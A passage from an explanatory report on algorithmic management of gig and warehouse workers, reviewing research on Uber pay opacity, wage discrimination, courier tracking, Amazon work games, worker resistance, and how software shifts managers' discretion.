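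Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and people with grievances may have been more likely to join. The average earnings are therefore a less reliable guide to all drivers, but Uber's share still varied widely between trips.

Drivers also complained that they could no longer predict from experience what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Models trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023, far worse than guessing the average. But models trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, so dynamic pricing can't have made all older experience useless.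 Changes in how Uber recorded its data may have made some of the models less accurate. Models trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 for 2024, which suggests that drivers could learn the new pay patterns if Uber kept them unchanged for long enough.

The loss of the fare looks more lasting. Drivers used to see it, but Uber removed it, and they can't work it out from experience. In December 2024 Uber began to show drivers its average share for each week, but drivers can't tell from an average that Uber keeps a larger share of expensive fares. Uber also calculates the figure differently from the researchers, by first subtracting passenger discounts and fees paid to third parties. Uber still has the fare for every trip, so hiding it from drivers gives the company an information advantage over them and isn't just poor app design.

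### Pay that differs from driver to driver

Once a company sets pay separately for each trip, it can also pay people differently for the same work. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the law professor Dubal (2023) defines the term as paying workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas that draw on detailed data about location, behaviour, supply and demand. The definition includes how a platform hands out work. Two drivers on identical rates earn different hourly wages if one waits two minutes for the next trip and the other waits twenty.

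Dubal spent more than eight years among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising in the San Francisco Bay Area, and also campaigned alongside them. Those who depended most on the work often compared it to gambling. A part-time driver in Los Angeles said, "You've got it figured out, and then it all changes." For all its faults, Taylor's system was supposed to give workers rules that they could know and cite in a complaint, and Dubal argues that platforms have abandoned even this. The research shows in depth how unpredictable pay feels to people who live on it. It can't reveal the formulas that set the pay, and Dubal doesn't claim that it does.

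Economists have long studied the equivalent practice in shops, where a seller charges each customer the most they would pay. Kala (2025) notes that this can be efficient while shifting the gains from one side to the other. Suppose a trip is worth £16 to a platform, and three drivers would accept no less than £9, £12 and £15. If the platform must pay everyone the same, it does best to offer £12. Two drivers accept, the platform makes £8, and the first driver gets £3 more than their minimum. If the platform knows each driver's minimum, it can pay £9, £12 and £15. All three trips then take place and the platform makes £12, but each driver earns only their minimum, which leaves the first driver £3 worse off than under equal pay.

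Nobody outside Uber knows whether it looks for the lowest pay each driver will take, and Dubal accepts that outsiders can't check. The company has called the suggestion that it varies prices by profiling users "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", using drivers' preferences and patterns of behaviour. This suggests that offers are becoming more personal, but it doesn't show that Uber is looking for each driver's minimum.

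Drivers have tried to find out for themselves. The American radio station WFDD (2023) reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly more, and they could only guess why. Pay can also differ without any profiling. Dubal discusses a study of more than a million drivers, co-written by an Uber employee, which found that men earned more than women partly because they drove faster and had more experience with the app. Dubal counts this as wage discrimination too, because Uber chose a formula that rewards speed and experience. But the difference matters to a driver who wants to know whether Uber has estimated their personal minimum, and the driver can't tell from the offers on the screen.

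### The dot on the customer's map

Food delivery apps leave some information off the customer's screen, and the courier has to deal with the consequences. Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers of Chinese delivery platforms for *When Data Becomes Judgment*. Customers see a dot on a map and a predicted arrival time. If the dot stops, many assume that the courier is wasting time, although the courier may be waiting for the kitchen or may have lost phone signal. One customer saw a courier approach, turn round and stop somewhere else, and concluded that the courier had slipped in another order. The courier may well have been following the platform's own plan for several deliveries, which the map doesn't show.

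Couriers can't see the customer's screen, so they learn from experience what it probably shows and change how they work. One courier gave up local shortcuts because they passed through places with no signal, where the dot marking the courier's location would disappear. Others sent messages to explain delays before anyone complained, or first delivered the order most likely to look suspicious. These couriers know more about the delay than the customer does, but they have no official record to back them up.

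The platform often has the missing context because it needs it to assign deliveries. Some Chinese platforms give couriers extra time for waiting at red lights but don't show customers these waits. Meng and colleagues spoke to no designers, so they can't say whether platforms leave out the reasons for commercial gain or because explanations are hard to fit on a small screen. They suggest that platforms show a range of arrival times and a short reason for a delay, such as a queue at the restaurant.

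This looks more like bad interface design than a lasting transfer of information power. Customers and couriers both wanted the explanations, and a platform could give many of them without revealing how it sets pay or ranks couriers. But it has little reason to provide them soon as long as customers blame the courier. The interviews relied on memory and didn't match couriers with customers from the same delivery, so they can't show how often customers wrongly blame the courier.

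### What workers find out, and what secrecy prevents

Workers recover some information by pooling what they know and keeping their own records. Experienced drivers on the forums that Rosenblat and Stark studied told newcomers not to chase the surge. Some kept logs of their trips or installed dashboard cameras. A driver near Austin, Texas, lost about half the pay for one trip when the passenger complained that the route was inefficient. The driver sent Uber a video in which the passenger gave every direction, and Uber restored the money.

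The data requests produced the actual fares for a large number of trips, which the forums couldn't do. But this took an organisation, a team of researchers and two years of work, and the results came out more than two years after dynamic pricing began. Uber can change the formula again at any time. For this reason Dubal doubts that transparency alone will help drivers much and proposes a ban on such pay-setting. Pooled information can show what a platform did last year, but it helps a driver much less when they have a few seconds to decide on an offer.

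Some secrecy protects other people. If drivers can't see a destination before they accept a ride, they can't refuse passengers who are going to neighbourhoods they dislike. Open rules also make cheating easier. Some passengers set their pick-up point just outside a surge area, then phoned the driver to come to their real location. Kellogg Insight, a publication of Rahman's business school, describes freelancers trying to raise their ratings by offering discounts for high scores, splitting one project into several contracts to collect several good reviews from a friendly client, or cancelling a job that was going badly. *From Opacity to Transparency* considers a similar trade-off in recruitment, where openness about an automated evaluation may reduce applicants' stress but also encourage them to put on an act.

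These are good reasons to keep part of a rating formula secret. They don't justify refusing an appeal, because a platform can correct a mistaken score without publishing the formula. They also don't explain why Uber hides the passenger's fare after a trip, when the passenger has paid and the driver has no decision left to manipulate. The driver could only use the fare to work out how much Uber kept, and perhaps to ask for more.

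## How software assigns, rates and penalises work

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews studies from several disciplines on how employers use software to control workers. It starts from Richard Edwards's three tasks of control and identifies two mechanisms for each. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding.

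| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | What the worker can still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Customer demand, stock levels, words typed in a chat | A narrower set of shifts, jobs or actions | Which of the remaining options to take |
| Recommending | Past results and details of the current case | A suggested action or order of priority | Whether to follow it, if refusing carries no penalty |
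| Recording | Scans, location, speed, keystrokes | A log or an hourly rate | How to work between one recorded event and the next |
| Rating | Scores from customers, managers and colleagues | An average, a ranking or a prediction | How to earn good scores, and sometimes whom to work for |
| Replacing | A low score and a pool of other workers | A closed account and a job for someone else | Whether to appeal, open a new account or leave |
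| Rewarding | A record of the behaviour the company wants | More work, higher pay or points in a game | Whether the reward is worth the effort |

An employer usually combines several of these mechanisms. In the courier example, the customer's four stars counted towards a rating that then restricted the courier to quieter evenings. The review can show how each mechanism works but not how common it is. Its cases also lean towards harm because Kellogg and colleagues set out to correct a literature that had mostly studied efficiency.

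### Restricting and recommending

Restricting means showing workers only certain information or allowing them only certain actions. At one hospital, pharmacy assistants had to restock the robots that stored medicines. Software limited the assistants' loading requests in real time so that waiting patients got their prescriptions sooner. But the assistants had to fit their loading into the gaps, and their work became more intense.

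Workers resist restrictions mainly by avoiding the situations in which they apply. Some Uber drivers switched off the app in certain neighbourhoods, waited in residential areas to avoid passengers from bars, or logged off often to escape long trips. Going offline costs drivers money because they get no offers. Some Airbnb hosts who preferred long stays but could be penalised for declining short ones found a cheaper way. They set profile filters that kept short-stay guests from asking.

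When software only recommends, the worker still makes the decision, at least formally. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used software to decide which messages they should answer first. Its analysis showed that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times as likely as "suicide" to predict that someone needed emergency help. By moving such messages up the queue, the charity cut the wait for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. The counsellors still chose what to write, and they had information that none of them could have gathered alone.

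Workers who receive recommendations from software keep their discretion only if their employer tolerates refusals. Salespeople at a telecommunications company received software recommendations about which customers to approach, without reasons, and these often contradicted their own judgement. They earned commission, so a bad recommendation cost them money. Many only pretended to comply, and the company eventually dismissed many of them. Fashion buyers at another firm adapted their software's suggestions to fit their own experience.

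### Recording and rating

Recording can reveal very small differences in work. The delivery company UPS calculated that saving each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million. A driver can still decide how to handle an awkward delivery, but any extra minutes appear in the data.

UPS drivers resisted through their union, which negotiated limits on how the company could use the data. UPS kept its records, but it had to mention the tracking in drivers' contracts, could not track them without telling them, and could not discipline them on the basis of data alone.

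Rating systems turn other people's opinions of a worker into a score. One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" score, which combined the contractor's record of meeting budgets and deadlines with ratings from managers, colleagues and clients. Contractors with high scores got better access to new projects. One product manager promised a team their scores as soon as they finished the current stage of the work. The manager still had personal power over the team, and the rating system added something new to bargain with.

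Freelancers also bargained over ratings. Some asked clients to guarantee a high score before they signed a contract, and some worked for free to avoid a low one. These deals help explain why so many people on freelance platforms have nearly perfect scores. That problem led the platform in Rahman's study to adopt a secret formula, which made the system harder for all its freelancers to understand.

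### Replacing and rewarding

Platforms can remove workers automatically and recruit others quickly. The freelance platform Upwork closed the accounts of people who regularly submitted proposals but won no projects. Many such platforms have about three contractors for every client, so they can lose some without much difficulty. People with rare skills are harder to replace and may gain opportunities, while those with common skills have little bargaining power. Some online workers with bad ratings opened new accounts, and others used forums to learn how to regain access to closed ones.

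Software can use incentives instead of threats to motivate workers. One employer turned sales into a basketball game, where closing a deal with an interested customer counted as an easy shot and a cold call as a harder one. Large screens around the office showed the score. Some salespeople thought the game was unfair and never bothered to learn its rules.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, most tasks paid the equivalent of $1 to $2 an hour, but a few paid $10 to $20. The better-paid tasks disappeared quickly, so workers had to choose between steady low pay and waiting for something better. Some wrote programs that alerted them when a suitable task appeared. These programs helped them compete with one another but didn't increase the number of well-paid tasks.

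### Constant small choices

In Cameron's (2024) seven-year qualitative study of the ride-hailing industry, many drivers said that they liked the work and found choice in it, even though the apps controlled them in many ways.

Cameron's explanation starts with how apps divide up the job. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Cameron estimated that a driver who completes a dozen rides in a shift has more than a hundred interactions with the software. Many require a decision, such as whether to accept a trip or where to wait for the next one.

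Drivers responded to these decisions in two ways. Some generally followed the app's suggestions, hoping to benefit. Others tried to manipulate it by switching it on and off, or by declining several rides in a row to raise the surge price. Cameron points out that these approaches are practically opposites, yet both made drivers feel skilful and kept them working enthusiastically. Burawoy had found much the same among machine operators. Drivers who try to manipulate the app still meet the company's main need, which is for them to stay online.

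Drivers can make many choices within a narrow range. A driver may decide forty times in a shift whether to accept a trip but have no say in the fare, Uber's share of it or the rules for closing accounts. *Freedom under algorithms* (2025), an article on the ethics of algorithmic management, adds that people choose freely only if they can roughly foresee the consequences. By this standard, a driver who declines a third trip without knowing what would happen after a fourth refusal is not choosing freely. Cameron and the article can both be right, because Cameron describes how drivers experience their work and the article sets out what freedom requires.

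Cameron calls ride-hailing a "good bad" job because people find it attractive and meaningful, which can hide its structural problems. Cameron also says that most people doing app-based work enjoy it or at least prefer it to their alternatives. Their satisfaction is still evidence in the job's favour, since they know those alternatives better than researchers do. But drivers who disliked the work may have left sooner, in which case those who remain would be more content than everyone who has tried it.

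### Work games in Amazon warehouses

Warehouse workers have fewer decisions to make than drivers, and a manager is usually nearby. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports two years of ethnographic research among Amazon warehouse workers in the United States. Cheon followed three worker-run online communities from September 2020, interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states, read union material and attended a union event. The researchers didn't observe the warehouse floor, and workers who look for tips online may use more tricks than their colleagues.

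Workers scan their badges to log in, then scan items and shelves as they work. The system measures the time between scans, uses it to calculate an hourly rate and records long gaps as "time off task". Workers reported that new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, had to handle more than 200 an hour. In peak season the target was 420, or about one every nine seconds. Workers could have to explain a gap of a few minutes, and one said that more than two hours of time off task led to instant dismissal.

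Workers had found many ways to improve these numbers:

- Someone storing ten copies of a book was supposed to scan and shelve them one at a time. One worker scanned a copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelved all ten together.
- A picker whose cart had a printer printed barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them on the spot, which avoided repeated trips.
- Pickers who got a route with widely spaced items logged out for five minutes. The system gave the route to somebody else, and they usually got a better one when they returned.
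- Two friends at neighbouring stations scanned an item for each other during breaks, so that neither showed a gap long enough to count as time off task.

The first two tricks may actually save time, and they draw on knowledge of the job that isn't built into the scanning procedure. The third leaves a colleague with the bad route, and the fourth gives the worker a few minutes' rest. Most of the tricks also keep the rate high, which is what Amazon wants, so Cheon and Erickson interpret them as a mixture of resistance and consent, in which workers deceive the system but accept the rate as the goal of the game. Others refused to play, for example by using a false GPS location to clock in before they arrived.

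Burawoy's operators agreed on a ceiling for their output, but Amazon's workers mostly played alone. They shared tricks online but rarely at work, where the pace was fast and their stations kept them apart. Cheon and Erickson found little collective action and suggest two possible reasons: the system measures each person separately, and Amazon closely watches and obstructs attempts to organise.

### Resisting together

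Workers who act together can change the data that a system responds to. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their Uber and Lyft apps at the same time, just before flights landed. A driver who did this alone would only have missed a passenger, but together the drivers caused the software to detect a shortage of cars and raise fares, and they then logged back in.

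Groups can also collect information that a platform leaves out. Mechanical Turk let clients rate workers but not the reverse. Academics built a separate site, Turkopticon, where workers could warn one another about clients who treated them badly. In Europe, couriers for the delivery company Deliveroo organised protests under the name "#slaveroo".

Ferrari and Graham, who study platform work, use the term "fissures" for moments when algorithms don't govern as intended. They argue that fissures show a platform's power to be partial, but don't always leave workers better off. Companies also learn from them. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 managers of food and grocery delivery platforms about workers' resistance. The managers described a cycle of noticing a tactic, deciding what it meant and acting on it. If a company closes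 a loophole that a courier found, the courier has done some of the company's testing without pay. The researchers ask whether workers inadvertently strengthen the systems they resist.

By this standard, the UPS agreement was worth more to workers than most tricks, which last only until the company changes the software. Its rule against disciplining drivers on data alone still applies when the company buys a better tracking system.

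### What the Wolt case shows

Some companies use much the same technology more gently. *Working with Wolt* (Kusk and Bossen, 2022), a six-month ethnographic study of the food delivery platform Wolt in Denmark, describes "lenient algorithmic management", although an app assigned deliveries to self-employed couriers there as on other platforms. Couriers found ways to get more out of their deliveries, working hours and vehicles, and relied heavily on one another to learn how.

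Part of the leniency may come from Wolt not rating its couriers. AlgorithmWatch's *Wolt* (2022), an article by a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, quotes the company as saying that it offers deliveries based only on location and vehicle type, and doesn't rank or rate couriers. If this is true, one angry customer can't reduce the number of offers a courier gets the following week. AlgorithmWatch couldn't verify the statement, and couriers disputed it. After ten months, one courier in Berlin still didn't know how the app worked, and felt that the algorithm sometimes liked him and sometimes didn't.

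A Finnish master's thesis by Hyvönen (2021) found that Wolt couriers valued their freedom, their income and the company's support service. Wolt's managers rejected the term "algorithmic management". But delivery isn't an easy job, even when control is lenient. A student who had moved from Sheffield to Copenhagen wrote in Notes from Below's *A cycle of struggles in Copenhagen* (2020) that they had expected Denmark's strong labour movement to prevent exploitative conditions, but were wrong. A Nordic Council of Ministers (2024) comparison of Foodora, Just Eat and Wolt in Denmark and Norway found the work physically demanding and mentally exhausting.

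In Budapest, where Szabó (2025) did fieldwork between January and April 2025, Wolt relied on migrant couriers and left their management to intermediary firms, which controlled them more tightly than Wolt controlled couriers in Denmark. This is the best evidence that company policy matters, because the level of control differed on the same platform. However, Denmark and Hungary have different labour markets, the studies took place years apart, and the migrants may have had fewer other jobs to turn to. The comparison shows that the technology doesn't dictate how much discretion couriers have, but it doesn't show which of the other differences matters most.

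Research on other platforms also suggests that algorithmic control differs from one platform to another. Kellogg and colleagues describe a comparison of three platforms that offered similar small online tasks. Mechanical Turk let workers compete for tasks, so they had to be constantly on call. CloudFactory organised work more like an assembly line, with controls on how much each person did, and its workers could choose their hours more freely. *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* draws on five years of research on delivery and cleaning work in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York, and argues that control differs between workers as well as between platforms.

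Wolt's couriers in Denmark had more discretion than many other platform workers, but the people who design and run the system could still reduce that discretion.

### What surveys can show about autonomy and strain

*Computer in command* (2024) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) carried it out with Nordic think tanks and the support of trade unions. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% of workers experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. They reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and more worry about losing their jobs. Among Swedish warehouse workers, those who experienced more algorithmic control had less autonomy.

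As with the Eurofound research on performance monitoring, this association doesn't show that the software is the cause. A warehouse with tight delivery targets may both buy more tracking software and put more pressure on its staff in other ways. Union members may also differ from other workers, for example by knowing more about monitoring or having better protection against it.

The survey's most useful finding is that job satisfaction, autonomy and trust were still at normal levels under algorithmic management where employees had a lot of influence and managers made decisions openly. In Finland, however, most respondents did not report being happy with how their employer communicated, or having a say in how it used algorithms. Employers who consult their staff probably treat them better in other ways too, so the survey can't show how much consultation itself helps. A stronger study would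 follow the same workers before and after their employer introduced the software, and compare them with workers at similar sites that didn't yet have it.

Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, asked a narrower question. They wanted to know whether supportive management, such as training, fair pay and clear feedback, still improves performance when software controls the work closely. They surveyed 464 people in India who worked in ride-hailing, food delivery and parcel delivery. Their theory was that support makes workers feel they have a lasting relationship with the platform, and that this feeling makes them work better. The second step might depend on how much control they face, which the researchers expressed as:

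Y = θ(W) × M + g(X, W) + U

Y is a worker's performance, M is how strongly they feel this relationship, and W is the intensity of algorithmic control. X is background facts such as age, experience and platform, g is the part of performance that these facts and the level of control predict, and U is everything left over. The quantity of interest is θ(W), the increase in performance that goes with a stronger relationship at each level of control.

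The researchers used double machine learning rather than a simple regression, which would assume that θ rises or falls in a straight line as control increases. They trained models to predict each worker's performance and feeling of relationship, then studied only the prediction errors. If the models predict scores of 3.8 and 3.5 for someone whose actual scores are 4.1 and 4.0, the errors are 0.3 and 0.5. The researchers estimated the shape of θ from how these errors move together at different levels of control.

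The estimated effect of support on performance through this feeling was 0.088 in the quarter of workers whom software controlled least, 0.041 in the middle half and 0.092 in the quarter it controlled most. The corresponding effect on wellbeing hardly differed between the groups. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on performance in the middle half to a "murky middle", where software limits workers without giving them clear rules, and the stronger effect under the most control to systems that are strict but transparent.

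The data can't confirm this explanation, because the questionnaire measured how intense the control felt, not how clear it was. The study also doesn't estimate the effect of control itself. Workers under heavy control could be much less happy than others and still benefit as much from training. All the data came from one survey, in which workers rated their own performance, and the method can adjust only for things the survey asked about. The dip disappeared when the researchers used a simpler, linear model for the predictions. They took this as a reason to prefer flexible models, but it also means the result depends on the choice of model. The study gives good reason to doubt that every increase in control has the same effect, but it is weak evidence for recommending strict control with clear rules.

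### Why some workers prefer software to a boss

Flexibility is the reason workers most often give for choosing platform work. A driver can log off to collect a child from school, while an employee may need a supervisor's permission. Kellogg and colleagues also cite workers who value its autonomy and variety, although these often come with low pay, isolation and irregular hours.

Some workers also expect software to treat them more fairly. Clients on online freelance platforms often discriminated at first against people from poorer countries, but these freelancers could eventually overcome the stereotype once the platforms displayed data on the quality of their work. Another study in the review found that employers who used algorithmic systems to settle disputes could follow due process more closely than those who relied on personal relationships. Scores can still be unfair, however, because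 the customers who rate workers can be prejudiced too.

Software that measures everybody in the same way doesn't necessarily end favouritism. Amazon's system sometimes recorded work as idle time, and a manager had to decide whether to believe the worker's explanation. In one case, the system showed a worker on break for an hour, and the managers accepted that this was a mistake. The worker felt lucky to have a decent relationship with them, and said colleagues who got on less well with their managers could get into trouble over the same error.

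## What happens to managers' discretion

The Amazon managers who believed the worker rather than the software were using their discretion. Managers rarely lose discretion all at once, because even a routine decision has several parts, and a company can take some of them from supervisors and leave the rest.

### A warning for low output

In a hypothetical warehouse, a supervisor notices that one picker has been slow all week. Knowing that the picker spent two days fetching heavy goods from the top shelves, the supervisor talks to them privately and writes nothing down. Another picker, who was just as slow because of long chats at the loading dock, gets a written warning. The supervisor also tends to be harder on people they dislike.

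The company then buys performance software. Under the vendor's default setting, anyone whose weekly rate is below 85% of the site's average gets a warning. HR keeps this setting because nobody there has a reason to prefer another number. On Monday the software drafts warnings for both pickers. The supervisor has until the end of the shift to send them or choose an excuse from a menu that includes "equipment failure" and "approved absence" but not "heavy goods".

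| Part of the decision | Who held it before | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as output | The supervisor, who could see the work | The vendor's designers, who chose to count scans |
| How slow is too slow | The supervisor | The vendor, whose default HR accepted |
| Which excuses count | The supervisor | Whoever wrote the menu |
| Whether to send the warning | The supervisor | The supervisor, if the menu has a suitable excuse |
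| What happens after three warnings | The site manager | Head office, which set one policy for every site |

Small changes to the threshold can affect many people. Suppose the site has 200 pickers whose rates follow a bell curve around 100 items an hour, with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 85% of the average produces about 13 warnings a week, and a threshold of 90% produces about 32. Because the rule compares pickers with the average, the number of warnings would stay the same if everybody worked 10% faster.

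The supervisor still has formal authority over the warning, but people who may never have seen the warehouse now hold most of the real authority. Taylor's functional foremanship also divided a supervisor's job, but among eight people who all worked for the same company. Here an outside firm makes one of the most important choices.

### From the front desk to the design team

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a similar change in government in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They started from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of "street-level bureaucrats", officials such as social workers and police officers who deal directly with the public. Lipsky had argued that these officials' choices in individual cases largely determine what a policy means in practice.

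Bovens and Zouridis used Dutch student grants as one of their main examples. At first, officials assessed applications themselves and computers did little more than keep records. Then officials became "screen-level" bureaucrats, who entered details into a program that guided them through the assessment. In the final, "system-level" stage, computers handled ordinary applications from beginning to end. The remaining staff designed and maintained the system, managed the process or answered questions from the public. Traffic fines also reached this stage once a computer could match a speeding car's number plate to its owner and issue the fine.

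When software decides cases, its designers still have to interpret the rules. Suppose the law gives a larger grant to students who live away from home, and a student spends half of each week with their parents. An official could decide this one case after hearing the details, but a designer has to write a rule for every such student, probably before any of them has applied. Designers therefore have discretion over far more people than an official had, although they never decide an individual case.

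This worried Bovens and Zouridis because courts and parliaments were used to supervising the officials who applied the law, and paid much less attention to the people who turned it into software. They limited their argument to agencies that process large numbers of standard cases, and didn't expect the same change in teaching or nursing. Deciding whether to warn a worker for low output is more like deciding a student grant than like nursing. But a government's designers have to follow a published law, whereas the vendor who chose 85% only had to make a product that companies would buy.

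### What 6,000 managers report

Many managers who use such software don't feel that they have lost discretion. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, which asked about 15 uses of software, from scheduling shifts to punishing poor performance. A later OECD summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives the following adoption rates.

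| | Any tool | Tools that instruct | Tools that monitor | Tools that evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes software that collects data about workers without processing it, so an electronic record of working hours may count. Tools for punishing poor performance, like the one in the warehouse, are much less common. Across the six countries, 14% of firms used them, compared with 23% that used software to reward good performance. The exception is the United States, where more than three quarters of managers said their firm had at least ten of the 15 tools.

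Among managers whose firms used the tools, 60% said their own decisions had improved. They attributed this to more information, faster decision-making and more autonomy. The increase in autonomy suggests that software can add to managers' discretion as well as reduce it. For example, a manager who used to wait for head office's monthly report may now see a problem and deal with it the same day.

However, the same software can give a mid-level manager more autonomy while reducing that of the supervisors below them. The survey didn't cover those supervisors, and it couldn't include managers who had lost their jobs. Managers may also feel better informed without making better decisions. For instance, American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

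Nearly two thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, mentioned by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Another 27% said they couldn't easily follow the software's logic, and the same share thought it did too little to protect workers' health. In the warehouse, the vendor, the HR department and the supervisor could each reasonably blame one of the others for a bad warning. CEC European Managers, which represents managers, argues that managers are responsible for such systems and need to know enough to question vendors, but a supervisor who receives finished software from head office will rarely get the chance.

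### Centralisation without surveillance

A company can centralise knowledge even if it has no plan to watch individual workers. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees that had begun to use software from a vendor with about 50 employees. They call the two companies LogisticsCorp and AnalyticsTech. The researchers conducted 16 interviews, attended two of the vendor's workshops and spent two days watching the system's introduction at one site.

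The project came from a central department that compared the performance of LogisticsCorp's sites. Its head thought too many decisions relied on gut feeling and wanted better data. Because the software could monitor performance, German law required the department to get the agreement of the works council, the body that represents employees. The two sides agreed that workers could refuse to take part, that the data would be anonymous, that nobody would use it to judge individuals, and that nobody would take measurements during breaks. The software could have monitored workers in real time, but the agreement prohibited this.

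Engineers first visited the site, talked to shift leaders and asked workers about problems such as awkward workstations and long waits. Some workers then wore sensors for two weeks, each producing 3,000 to 4,000 data points a second. An algorithm identified movements such as walking, bending and lifting, and the software calculated walking distances and waiting times.

Workers had some power at this stage because they could spoil the data. When they distrusted the measurements, they left the sensors off, removed them from the measurement points or deliberately worked slowly. Some called themselves "lab rats". Managers and the works council worked hard to reassure them, and succeeded mainly because workers trusted their shift leaders and the council.

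Once the company had its data, it no longer needed the workers. Process engineers from the central department studied the results, which one engineer estimated at around 500 charts for a project. They proposed new layouts to reduce walking, machines to remove bottlenecks and shelving that required less bending. The software couldn't make these proposals itself because, as one engineer explained, it showed what was happening, but somebody with experience had to work out what was wrong. Data scientists prepared the figures, but the engineers were in charge because they understood the work.

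Head office needed local managers to persuade workers to take part and to check whether the results made sense, so it had to offer them something useful in return. But it could now see what happened at their sites in much more detail, and the best sites' figures would clearly become targets for the others eventually.

Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that the system centralised knowledge and disempowered workers, although management had not set out to build a surveillance system. The evidence for centralisation is strong, since head-office engineers learned things about each site that they hadn't known before. It is harder to tell how much influence workers lost. The company had no workshops where workers and managers discussed improvements, and the study doesn't establish that it had ever held them, so the software may have made it easier to continue excluding workers rather than started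 their exclusion. Workers also benefited from the agreement, including through protection from individual monitoring and a promise of no staff cuts.

This is a single case, in a country where workers have unusually strong rights. But those rights make it more informative, because LogisticsCorp had accepted most of the limits that critics of workplace surveillance ask for. The researchers also couldn't identify any company that used AnalyticsTech's software to give workers more power.

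### When managers overrule a hiring test

There is a good case for limiting managers' discretion if they use it badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half the workers left within about 99 days, although the firms had paid for several weeks of training.

A vendor sold these firms an online test of applicants' skills, personality and responses to situations at work. The vendor had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance to find out which questions best predicted it. Its proprietary algorithm then rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the colour and could ignore it, but the vendor had decided which answers earned a green rating.

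After a location introduced the test, the people it hired stayed about 25% longer, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between locations and hiring dates. This suggests that the test contained useful information, but recruiters might have known something that it missed. A recruiter who chooses a yellow applicant over a green one may have learned something important in the interview, or may just like the applicant. Hoffman and colleagues expressed this in a simple model:

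U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

U is how much the recruiter gains from hiring an applicant, a is the applicant's value to the firm, and b is anything else that appeals to the recruiter, such as a shared hobby. The weight on b is k, which runs from 0 for a recruiter who cares only about the firm's interests to 1 for one who ignores them. The b term can also represent honest mistakes, such as overconfidence in reading people. If k is 0, recruiters overrule the test only when they have better information, so those who overrule it more should make better hires. If they make worse hires, bias or error must play a part.

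To compare recruiters, the researchers counted every case in which someone hired an applicant while passing over another with a better colour. They divided this by the largest number of such cases possible for that group of applicants:

Exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] ÷ maximum

Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants the recruiter hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants they passed over. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs. A recruiter who hires two greens and one yellow has passed over three greens in favour of the yellow, which counts as three exceptions. The worst choice, two reds and a yellow, would have produced 19 exceptions, so the exception rate is 3 ÷ 19, or about 16%. The actual average was 22%.

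Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for the mix of applicants. At the firms that also measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that recruiters had accepted shorter stays in return for better work.

The study didn't randomly assign recruiters different amounts of discretion. Its data also left out job offers, so if every green applicant turned down a job and the recruiter then hired a yellow, the recruiter appeared to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues used several comparisons to limit this problem, but it remains a weakness. The recruiters were also unlikely to manage the people they hired. A supervisor who works beside someone every day has more information than a recruiter gets from an interview, and has to deal with the results of a bad decision.

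### When merchants knew better than the software

Field experiments in retail provide more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a tool that made decisions from data. On average, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

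The average combines two opposite effects. The merchants raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the software has little past data on a newer product, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular. For an older product, years of sales data are probably a better guide than a merchant's judgment.

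A later experiment found an overall benefit when merchants at a chain selling spare parts could change the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report that profitability was 4.92% higher on average than when the company relied on automation alone. Only 521 of the 17,476 products in the data were in the growth stage, according to the paper's appendix, so new products alone probably don't explain the gain.

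The experiments may have produced opposite results because people do better when they correct an algorithm's inputs than when they reject its outputs. The merchants in the later experiment could add what they knew about demand and leave the algorithm to calculate the stock. But the experiments may have differed in other ways, and the later result depends on the judgement of only 24 merchants.

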